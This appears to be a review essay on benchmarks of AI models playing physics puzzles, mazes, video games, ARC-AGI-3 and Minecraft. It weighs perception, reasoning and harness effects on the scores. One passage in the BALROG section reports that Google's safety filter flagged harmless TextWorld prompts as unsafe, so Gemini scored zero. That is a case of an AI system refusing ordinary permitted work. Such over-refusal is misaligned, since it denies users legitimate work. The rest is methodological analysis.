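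Even an inaccurate bounding box doesn't prove that a model failed to see the object. The model may have located the candle correctly but been unable to express its location as four numbers. Numbering the objects, as some of the DeepPHY games do, would help to distinguish a failure to see an object from a failure to give its coordinates.

The complete failure on full puzzles is weaker evidence than it sounds. There were only six puzzles, and a model that solves a third of such puzzles would still fail all six about 9% of the time. The published control loop also stops after ten actions. Every part takes at least one drag, and flipping a part takes a hover and a click, so a puzzle with several parts leaves few actions for correcting a bad click.

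A different problem with the event scores is that Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the written answers, including its own, and came first by three points. Triebel and colleagues conclude that the models lack human-like problem-solving, but they had no human players to compare them with. They also left out the strongest models of the day, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both come out in April.

They propose testing the "blind strategist" idea directly by having a large reasoning model decide what to do and a small model like UI-TARS do the clicking. If the plans are as good as they look, the pair should solve puzzles that neither model can solve alone.

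### Mazes as pictures and as text

Mazes allow a cleaner comparison than physics games because a grid of letters can contain everything that matters in the picture. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 maze images and asked for the shortest path, or for a statement that no path existed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from the images and 90 from the correct text grids. With a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 from the images and 80 from the grids. With extra reasoning switched off, it solved 6 from the images.

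When the older Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out its reading of the mazes, it described a 5 × 5 maze as 7 × 7, an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10 and a 9 × 9 maze as 11 × 11, which is two squares too many in each direction. It would make this error if it counted a border around the maze as extra squares. Whatever the cause, it then searched carefully for a path through the maze it had misread.

Rodríguez Salgado argues that GPT-5.5 can't plan a route by looking, even though it solved 96 of the mazes from the images. In this account, all the models turn the picture into a text grid and then try out paths square by square, much like breadth-first search (the BFS of the title), a standard algorithm that explores every route one step at a time. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 mazes. Sonnet 4.6 built a grid even when Rodríguez Salgado told it not to and to trace the path by eye instead.

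The evidence for this is direct for the Claude models, whose working is visible, and indirect for GPT-5.5. More reasoning would help almost any method of solving a maze. Rodríguez Salgado also notes that GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten harder 20 × 20 mazes, and takes this as a sign that it reaches the length limit before it finishes searching. Two of its answers did hit that limit. But on three other mazes it gave the right path length and got no credit because its path wasn't in the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of the model's paths may have been correct.

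The Claude results in the maze study show that a model can be good at searching for a solution and still fail because it misread the picture. Nor does a high score on a physics game played from pictures show that the model reasons in pictures, since it may have converted the scene to text first. But a maze involves no physics, so the study can't show how much of models' trouble with Angry Birds comes from misreading the picture.

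### When text doesn't help

Models sometimes do better with images than with text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisGym*, presented four puzzles both as images and as ASCII (drawings made of keyboard characters). GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the text. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and hardly changed on the other two, while the open models did badly in both forms. In a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did better with the image, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the irregular shapes and spacing of the ASCII digits. Mayer, Ballout and colleagues (2025), in *iVISPAR*, also found that models solved sliding-tile puzzles better from flat images than from text.

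The gap between pictures and text persists in newer models, at least outside physics. *CREATE* (2026) shows a model pictures of several things and asks for one word that connects them. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% of these puzzles, and the next best model solved 12.5%. Given the words instead of the pictures, the best model solved 90%. But people solved only 22.8% of the picture puzzles within three attempts, so the picture puzzles are hard for people too. A picture of a river bank could stand for "river", "water" or "bank", and the text version removes that part of the difficulty by giving the word the puzzle needs.

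### What a list of coordinates adds

The same objection applies to the JSON in the 28-level study. A typical game screen has a background, decorations and objects that play no part in the solution. A JSON file may leave these out, and it may label one object as the goal. Deciding what matters in a scene is a large part of solving a physics puzzle, and the program or person that wrote the file may have already done some of that work.

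Exact coordinates also let a model calculate. If a ball has a radius of 12 pixels and the floor has a gap from x = 310 to x = 330, a model given those numbers can work out that the ball is 24 pixels wide and the gap only 20, so the ball won't fall through, while a model given the picture has to notice a difference of four pixels. The human players had to judge by eye, which is a different skill from subtraction, so Gemini 3 Pro's 23 levels don't show that it is better than people at the game they played. People given only the JSON would probably do much worse than 61%.

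Calculation alone still doesn't solve a level. The model also has to know that a ball falls through a wide enough gap, and what it will do next. So this objection weakens the comparison with people more than it weakens the claim that Gemini 3 Pro knows some useful physics.

In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) varied the screenshot and the coordinates separately in several games. In one condition, the model listed the objects it saw, then chose its move using both the screenshot and its list. In others, it got an exact list from the game's memory, with or without the screenshot. The table shows average scores in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

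| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and own list | Screenshot and exact list | Exact list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8 | 13 | 0 |

All three models did best with the screenshot and the exact list together, which supports the view that poor vision limits their performance. But two of them scored zero with the exact list alone, and Baghel and Chopra conclude that models need the picture to make sense of the coordinates. In the shooting game VizDoom, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with the list alone (12 kills) than with the screenshot alone (5 kills).

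Claude's own list of objects raised its Breakout score from 0 to 12, even though the list contained no information that wasn't already in the screenshot. So Claude could locate the ball and the paddle well enough when asked to, but failed to use their positions when asked only for a move. A model can therefore score low from a screenshot even when it is able to locate the objects in it. The other two models were much worse at listing objects, and their own lists lowered their scores in the crowded game Space Invaders. Each condition had only two runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

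Baghel and Chopra also found that enlarging the original 160 × 210 image to 1,280 × 720 made Claude about twice as accurate at identifying objects. Enlarging an image adds no information about the scene, so a test that uses small screenshots may underestimate both a model's vision and its physical reasoning.

### Failures that remain after a correct reading

*Seeing Without Understanding*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, suggests that seeing is only part of the problem. It tested models on board games such as chess, separating how well they read the board from how well they applied the rules and thought ahead. When models misread a board, they tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. But they also misapplied the rules on boards they had read perfectly. They were much better at checking whether a completed move was legal than at predicting whether a future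 move was possible. Stronger versions of the models had the same problems.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reverses a game's rule while keeping the picture of the board the same. In Reversi, for example, the player with fewer pieces wins. Models were less accurate with the reversed rule. Physics games could cause similar errors where they depart from everyday experience. The Incredible Machine 2 has a ball that gains height with every bounce, and a model that sees it perfectly may still predict that it will slow down.

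*WorldLeague* (November 2026) tested eight recent models on physical tasks over 480 episodes and asked them how each scene began, what happened next and how it ended. The models answered every question correctly in 347 episodes, but still scored zero on the task in 249 of those (71.8%). Across all 480 episodes, 76.3% scored zero, which implies that models scored zero in about 117 of the other 133 (88%). Seeing the scene accurately therefore seems to help, but it is far from enough on its own.

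However, the models answered these questions at the end, after seeing the whole episode. On 12 tasks, one model also answered the question about the initial state before it acted. It got six right at the start and ten at the end, so a correct answer at the end doesn't guarantee that the model saw the scene correctly before acting. It completed three of the six tasks where it was right at the start and made no progress on the other three.

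Studies of other visual tasks disagree about whether failures come mainly from perception or reasoning. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of abstract visual puzzles, attributes about 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. This supports the seeing view only in part, because even perfect vision would leave the reasoning errors in the 43%. *MET-Bench* (2025) compares how well models keep track of changing objects in text and in images. It finds a large gap and attributes most of it to reasoning about the images rather than to perceiving them.

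*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* compares 13 models and finds a weak correlation (0.34) between how accurately their programs read the screen and how well they play. It concludes that the two abilities are largely independent. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.75, so a strong link remains possible.

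### A result that would decide

An experimenter could distinguish poor vision from poor physical reasoning by having the same model play the same new levels in three ways: with only the screenshot, with the screenshot and the model's own list of objects, and with the screenshot and a correct list. The correct list should include the decorations and omit anything the picture doesn't show, such as mass. Each model should get the same reasoning setting and number of attempts in all three.

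If vision is the problem, giving the model the correct list should bring its score close to the best possible, and it should fail with the screenshot mostly on levels where its own list was wrong. If the model lacks physical reasoning, it should still fail with the correct list, and about as often on levels where its own list was right as on levels where it was wrong.

To address the objection about calculation, the experimenter could add a condition with the positions in the correct list rounded to about the precision of a person's eye, for example to the nearest 10 pixels, and keep only levels whose solutions tolerate errors of that size. If Gemini 3 Pro still solved about four-fifths of the levels, exact arithmetic could not explain its success. If its success rate fell back to about a third, the JSON would have helped mainly by turning a physics puzzle into a geometry problem.

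## The case that scores measure the surrounding software too

Besides a screenshot, a harness can give a model a correct list of objects, memory, tools, hints and time to think. On this view, a game score always measures the model together with its harness, clock, tools and budget.

Two Pokémon games show how large the effect can be. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue on a public stream, but in *VideoGameBench* it failed to reach the first checkpoint of the very similar Pokémon Crystal. On the stream, the model had help that *VideoGameBench* forbids. The harness had special tools for finding paths and managing memory, and its developer changed it several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions.

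### Raw screens and whole games

VideoGameBench gives the model only the raw frames, the controls and the goal of the game, although the model may keep notes. The test set has ten commercial games from the 1990s, three of them secret. A model's score for a game depends on the last checkpoint it reached. The score is how far into a walkthrough video that checkpoint appears, as a percentage of the video's length.

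In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the top score of 0.48%. In a version with three of the games, which pauses while the model thinks, they scored 1.6%. Both scores come from the same checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8%, and the second is higher only because it is averaged over three games instead of ten. With the pause, GPT-4o also reached the Kirby checkpoint, which was the only change in the main results. By a finer hand count, the models got further with the pause, but still not beyond the opening of any game.

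For VideoGameBench, a person completed the first levels of a few games with the same information as the models. This weakens Triebel and colleagues' explanation that the models lacked information from the manuals, though the person may have known the games already.

Mouse control is a more likely cause of failure in at least one game. In a practice game that required clicking on targets, Claude and Gemini hit all ten. In another that required dragging a marker along a path, Claude completed one level out of ten and Gemini completed none. The Incredible Machine depends on dragging, so the models' zero scores on it are very weak evidence about their physical reasoning.

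Newer models have progressed much further in similar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that relied only on vision. That run was streamed and followed different rules, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave models more help. Its six games include NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, and a simplified relative of Minecraft. The model reads a description of the scene, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and a history of 16 observations. If it writes an invalid command, the harness reports the error and makes a default move so play can continue.

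GPT-4o averaged 32.3% progress in BALROG from text alone, compared with 0.09% in VideoGameBench. The harness doesn't explain the whole gap, because most of BALROG's games are much smaller and several award points for partial progress. In NetHack, which is also part of BALROG, the best model got less than 2% of the way.

Adding a picture to the text lowered GPT-4o's average to 22.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8%. Gemini's gain may not be real. One of the six games, TextWorld, has no pictures, and Gemini scored zero in it because Google's safety filter flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. If the average with pictures excludes TextWorld, the matching text average for the other five games is 25.2%, and the filter would account for nearly all of the gain.

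### The same tasks on three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of the clock, using 20 game tasks, such as steering a snake to five apples, and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction. The model gets one screenshot per second of task time, with labels on the things it can click.

The experiments used a running clock (the wall clock), a paused clock and a token clock. The token clock moves the task forward by one second for every 64 tokens (pieces of words) the model generates, regardless of the server's speed.

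The table shows the percentage of tasks that six models completed with low reasoning effort. The wall-clock figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Wall clock | Token clock | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.3 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
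| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3 | 22.0 | 16.0 |

Kimi-K3 ties for last place on the wall clock and for second place on the paused clock, where it has time to think and completes almost three times as many tasks. Its wall-clock score alone would make it look no better at these tasks than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model built for fast conversation.

The token clock removes differences between servers, but someone still has to choose how many tokens count as one second, and that choice affects how models compare. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Kimi-K3 by 30 percentage points at 64 tokens per second, but at 128 both complete 58% of the tasks.

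The clock also determines whether more reasoning helps. On the paused clock, all six models did better with high reasoning effort. On the wall clock, Tang and colleagues ran nine models at both effort settings. Six did worse with high effort, and the other three gained at most 1.3 points. In a game of Gomoku with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates before its first move and ran out of time.

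GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the wall clock, averaging 42.7% at high effort. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, gives its pass rate as 36%, but that is the share of tasks it completed in all three runs. Tang and colleagues didn't run Astra on the other two clocks, so it is unclear from their results how many of its failures came from lack of time.

People completed 72.0% of the game tasks in real time, while the best agent completed 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The human lead is therefore partly due to speed, and it would probably shrink if the games paused while the agents chose their actions. On the web tasks, Astra completed 52.2% and people only 7.3%, probably because the instructions were long and the rules unfamiliar.

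### GPT-6 Astra plays Portal

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game in which the player opens linked holes in walls, floors and ceilings. Anything that enters one hole leaves the other at the same speed, and many puzzles depend on this momentum. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to the software controlling the game) and would have cost $571 at list prices.

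The harness, built by an enthusiast called CozyBlaze, paused the game while Astra was thinking. Astra received screenshots and information about the player character's position, then sent a sequence of inputs. The harness carried these out and paused the game again. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, and a version without the pauses lasts about two, so Astra spent roughly 11 hours thinking for each hour of play. Each tool call took about 26 seconds in total.

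The run shows that a general-purpose model can get through a long commercial game with three-dimensional puzzles if it has enough time and suitable controls. No model came close to this in the VideoGameBench results of 16 months earlier. The model had to choose where to aim and when to jump, and a flawed plan would have failed in the game's physics engine.

The run is much weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Portal appeared in 2007, and players have published complete walkthroughs, so Astra may have known many of the solutions. The position data gave it information that a human player has to judge from the screen, and the pauses removed time pressure from sections with moving platforms and countdowns. CozyBlaze is right that the run shouldn't count as a benchmark, because it was a single run with no comparison model and no version without the extra data.

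It would help to run Astra twice more, once without the position data and once on new levels that fans built after its training ended. If it still succeeded in both runs, neither recall nor the position data would plausibly explain its success.

### One model, two interfaces

ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games, gives the best measurements of how much a harness can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Some games involve simple gravity or bouncing, but the main challenge is discovering the rules. Nothing moves until the player acts, so speed doesn't matter.

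The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h/a)², with a cap just above human efficiency

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and later levels count for more. A model that solved only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so models rarely solved even the first level that efficiently.

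In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI looked for the cause. Misread images were an unlikely explanation because the official harness sent each frame as text. But the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and the brief accompanying notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model that took as many would lose its first observations before finishing.

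OpenAI changed two settings, neither of which gave Sol any information about the games. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is doubtful because official scores come from private games, which are harder than the public ones.

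ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of interface on the same 55 semi-private games, which model developers can't inspect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the first the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second, the Provider Adapter, adds the two features that OpenAI had switched on for Sol. It contains no hints, solvers or other game-specific tools.

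| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two effort settings because it takes the best result in each column. The gain is 35.9 points when both runs use maximum effort and 80.5 points when both use low effort. At maximum effort, the higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

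In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with low reasoning thinks in private and loses the result after each move. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but the run without reasoning was the most expensive in the table, which fits with the model writing long replies.

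Astra also wrote unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand in which `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` records two steps of a plan for the game's mechanisms. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out the rules of a game.

### The argument for a minimal harness

ARC Prize keeps the interface bare because a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. As an extreme example, it released a harness that completes every public game by replaying recorded human playthroughs, without using a model.

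Less extreme harnesses can have the same problem. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A developer who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated how well the system would do on a new game.

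The Foundation also infers from the 97.1% that perception doesn't limit the models. This holds for that game, but perception could still explain the failure on the second one. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. It rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private set, though those games are harder and the conversion lost some of the spatial logic.

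A common interface also treats all models alike. If each company chose its own settings, a difference in scores could come from the settings. ARC Prize also expects a truly general system to need no special preparation for an unfamiliar game.

These arguments are strongest against harnesses that contain knowledge of the task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games, most of them self-reported and obtained with different tools. The leaderboard mostly doesn't name the models, so it can't show how much of the range is due to the harnesses.

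### The argument for a rich one

OpenAI's best argument is that a minimal harness isn't neutral. The company trains its models to reason in private and keep that reasoning in the conversation, and its products work this way. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model in a condition it was never trained for and that few customers would choose. It also disadvantages models that reason in private compared with those that put more of their reasoning in the visible reply.

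A harness that keeps the model's reasoning makes the comparison with humans fairer, which supports OpenAI here. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Tools that run code are harder to justify in this kind of comparison. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. The human players had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That joint performance is what matters to someone deciding whether to use such a system.

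François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter. The Standard harness compares models when they have the same bare interface and must manage their own notes. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

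For tests of physical reasoning, it matters whether an addition to the harness gives the model information about the game. Retained reasoning and summaries of the model's own history don't, so if they turn a failure into a success, the model was already able to work out the solution. Coordinates, hints and path-finding tools do part of the task for the model, and a gain from them may mean that it can't do that part itself. Pausing the game adds no information, but it removes a real demand in games where a person would have to react. Some designers build harnesses that can separate these effects. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, has perception, memory and reasoning modules that can be switched on and off.

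The same distinction casts doubt on the earlier finding that o3 seemed to learn little from its failed tries in PHYRE. The prompt allowed only commands, so o3 could not leave itself notes. If the harness also dropped its private reasoning between tries, o3 had to work out again each time why the last ball had missed. Running o3 again with its reasoning retained would show whether the weakness came from the model or from its lack of memory.

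### When the model builds its own harness

The objection that a harness contains human intelligence would be much weaker if the model wrote the harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model used a standard coding tool to write a complete harness for itself, tried it on five games and revised it twice, with no human guidance in between. The other 20 games were used only for testing.

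Final scores for the 27 harness projects, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, ranged from zero to nearly full marks. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the 20 test games. After two revisions, scores had risen by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the test games. The models' revisions helped most on the games the models had already seen, a weakness ARC Prize also found in human designs.

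People are still better at this kind of engineering. Lehmann and Vahdati note that harnesses developed with human guidance reach 100% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Their designers could study the public games, so the 100% doesn't show how Sol would do on new ones. But the same model's scores on one set of games range from 13.3% to 100%, so a single score is uninformative unless the harness is named with it.

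## What Minecraft tests: planning, navigation and experiment

Minecraft has little physics to reason about, so its scores measure planning and knowledge of the game more than physical reasoning. Public wikis list what each item is made from and what to do first, but not where the materials are in a particular world. Two tests from 2026 rely less on the familiar recipes. In one, models navigate large, complicated buildings and towns, and in the other, they build circuits.

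### Falling sand, endless water and redstone

Many Angry Birds levels depend on what will fall when a certain block is removed, but in Minecraft usually nothing does, because most blocks stay up without support. Sand and gravel are the main exceptions. They drop straight down when the block beneath them disappears, and they stop on the next solid surface. They never slide or spread out, so a column of sand one block wide can stand fifty blocks high.

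In Minecraft, water spreads seven blocks from its source on flat ground, and the source never runs dry. If two sources on solid ground have a one-block gap between them, the gap becomes a third source, so a player can take any amount of water from a small pool. Someone who reasoned that matter can't come from nothing would wrongly expect the pool to run out.

Redstone is a powder that players lay on the ground as wire, but it works more like a logic puzzle with a distance limit than like electricity. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. A signal has a strength of up to 15 and loses one unit with every block, so it vanishes after at most 15 blocks. A component called a repeater restores it to full strength, but delays it and passes it in only one direction. Unlike the current in a real circuit, the signal doesn't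 divide when the wire branches.

### Keyboard and mouse, or a program

To get a log with keyboard and mouse, a model has to recognise a tree in the image, walk up to it, point the crosshair at the trunk and hold down a button for about three seconds. If the crosshair slips onto another block, the model has to start digging again. The game updates 20 times a second, so the player has 12,000 chances to act in ten minutes.

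Minecraft is much easier for a model that plays through a programming interface. With Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for Minecraft bots, one command finds the nearest log and another digs it out. The library reads positions from the game's data and turns the player to face the block, so the model doesn't need to see or aim. It can even locate iron ore hidden from a human player behind stone. The model still has to decide what to do and write code that does it.

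Fan and colleagues designed MineDojo in 2022 largely for agents that learn to act from images. Its list of tasks is long, but *MCU* (2023), a framework for testing Minecraft agents, points out that only the tasks with a clear reward signal can run as tests and that many entries repeat each other.

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues built Voyager, in which GPT-4 wrote programs that controlled a Minecraft player through Mineflayer. GPT-4 received the player's surroundings, inventory and error messages as text, and Voyager saved the programs that worked for GPT-4 to reuse. Voyager made iron tools in all three of its main runs and diamond tools in one, although GPT-4 never saw an image of the game.

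### From a log to an iron pickaxe

Making an iron pickaxe is a typical Minecraft task. The table gives its dependency graph, which shows what the player needs before each step.

| To get | The player uses up | The player must already have |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | Nothing |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks | Nothing |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Nothing |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
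| Cobblestone | A block of stone | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | Crafting table |
| Raw iron | A block of iron ore | Stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 1 raw iron, some fuel | Furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Crafting table |

A planner can start from the last row and work backwards. The three pickaxes need six sticks, which means making two batches from four planks. The crafting table and the wooden pickaxe bring the total to 11 planks, and three logs provide 12. The remaining plank is enough fuel to smelt only one and a half of the three ingots. The player can either get a fourth log or also burn the two spare sticks and the wooden pickaxe, which is no longer needed once the stone one exists.

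This takes planning, but it involves no forces, masses or motion. A language model may not even need to plan, because many tutorials describe the same chain and a model trained on the wiki can reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues also treat the game's basic mechanics as widely known. Changing the recipes and giving the model the new list could distinguish planning from recall. A model would do about as well as before if it plans, but would keep collecting the wrong materials if it relies on memory.

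A long game also requires a lot that the crafting recipes don't cover. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a new world in October 2026 and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, talked in the game's chat and wrote 2,783 programs without human help. They had iron tools within 14 minutes but took 27 hours and 14 minutes to kill the dragon.

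About half of that time came after they reached the dragon's home, where they had to destroy ten crystals that heal the dragon. The agents died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes across the team. It seems they mostly knew what to do but had trouble surviving long enough to do it. The run is strong evidence that these agents can pursue one goal through thousands of dependent steps. It doesn't show whether one agent could have done it alone, since the agents shared discoveries and recovered each other's lost items. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate Minecraft benchmark, MineCollab, to test that kind of teamwork.

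After a setback, a player has to make a new plan from whatever is left, which can be harder than making the original plan. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour test in which Astra got further than any other AI system. Astra began farming potatoes after a creeper, a monster that explodes, blew up its character.

### Navigation in Mine Odyssey

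*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation without any crafting. Its 180 tasks are set in 30 real places that volunteers rebuilt in Minecraft, including the White House, Versailles and parts of Cape Town. In each task, the model must visit 2 to 12 named stops, such as rooms or landmarks, in order. The player can open doors and climb ladders but can't break blocks or fly, and there are no monsters.

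The model works from screenshots and can open a map that marks its destinations. It moves with short commands:

```
mcapi look --yaw -90 && mcapi press MOVE_FORWARD 2.0
```

A single command can turn the player to face a given direction and walk forward for two seconds. The model can combine such commands into scripts, or take a new screenshot partway through a walk and stop if something is in the way. It therefore has to use the screenshots to navigate, but doesn't need fine mouse control. Cao and colleagues hide the exact coordinates of the destinations and switch off automatic route-finding.

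The game keeps running while the model thinks, but this matters little because it is always noon and nothing attacks the player. Each task has a limit of six hours and 500 decisions. A stop counts only if the player comes within 3.5 blocks of it and is at most 1.5 blocks above or below it, so standing in the room underneath doesn't count.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by six of the eight models. The other two, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, scored below 18%.

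| Model | All tasks | Outdoors | Indoors | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 251 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 32.7 | 243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 | 306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 410 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 23.9 | 30.4 | 9.1 | 363 |

Astra completed 21 more tasks than Opus 5.5, which is unlikely to be luck, and did so at medium reasoning effort while Opus 5.5 ran at maximum. Cao and colleagues point out that Astra's lead is larger indoors (10 of 55 tasks) than outdoors (11 of 125), but chance could easily explain that difference. Astra's routes weren't especially direct. On the tasks each model completed, a near-shortest route averaged about 63% of the distance Astra walked and 68% of the distance Opus 5.5 walked, though the two didn't complete exactly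 the same tasks.

### Where the explorers got stuck

Among the weaker models, DeepSeek, Grok and GLM failed to reach the first stop in about half of all tasks. Gemini reached the first stop in 70% of tasks but completed only 26.7%. It spent more than half of its turns in long stretches within one block of the same spot, often checking the map and processing screenshots. Astra spent 2.7% of its turns this way.

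In one White House task, DeepSeek and Astra came to a blocked passage on the way to the Queen's Bedroom. DeepSeek revisited the nearby rooms for 143 minutes until it ran out of decisions. Astra looked around, went back to another doorway and arrived in 2.4 minutes. In Hagia Sophia, Astra and Claude Opus 5 entered the same passage with a door at the end. Astra turned right and found the stairs. Opus 5 went up to the door and then moved away without taking the opening to the stairs, which was visible on its right.

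These cases suggest that the successful models are better at abandoning a route that doesn't work. In an experiment that supports this, Cao and colleagues painted a route on the ground, as a green trail with arrows, for the two open-weight models to follow. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 23.9% to 21.1%, and GLM's didn't change. The trail should have helped a great deal if choosing a route had been the main difficulty. The models may have failed to recognise the trail or to steer along it.

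Small changes in these scores mean little, however. The comparison with the trail implies that GLM normally completes 18.3% of tasks, while the main results give 15.6%. If both figures come from the same settings, repeating the test can shift a score by 2.7 percentage points. Showing the player's position and a small local map on the screen had a larger effect, raising DeepSeek's score by 6.1 points.

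Mine Odyssey thus tests whether a model can explore, keep track of its position and recover from wrong turns. Knowledge of the real places may also help, since a model could have learned roughly where the Queen's Bedroom is. Running the same tasks on mirror-image maps would test this, because the routes would be equally long but any remembered layout would be reversed.

### Experiments with redstone in SciCrafter

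SciCrafter, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests whether a model can discover a rule by experiment and then use it to build something. In each task, the model builds a redstone circuit that lights lamps in a required pattern when someone presses a button. The benchmark has 25 tasks, with five kinds at five levels, and the number of lamps rises from 4 to 64. The model can press the button up to 50 times per task to see what its circuit does. It works through text commands and receives no images.

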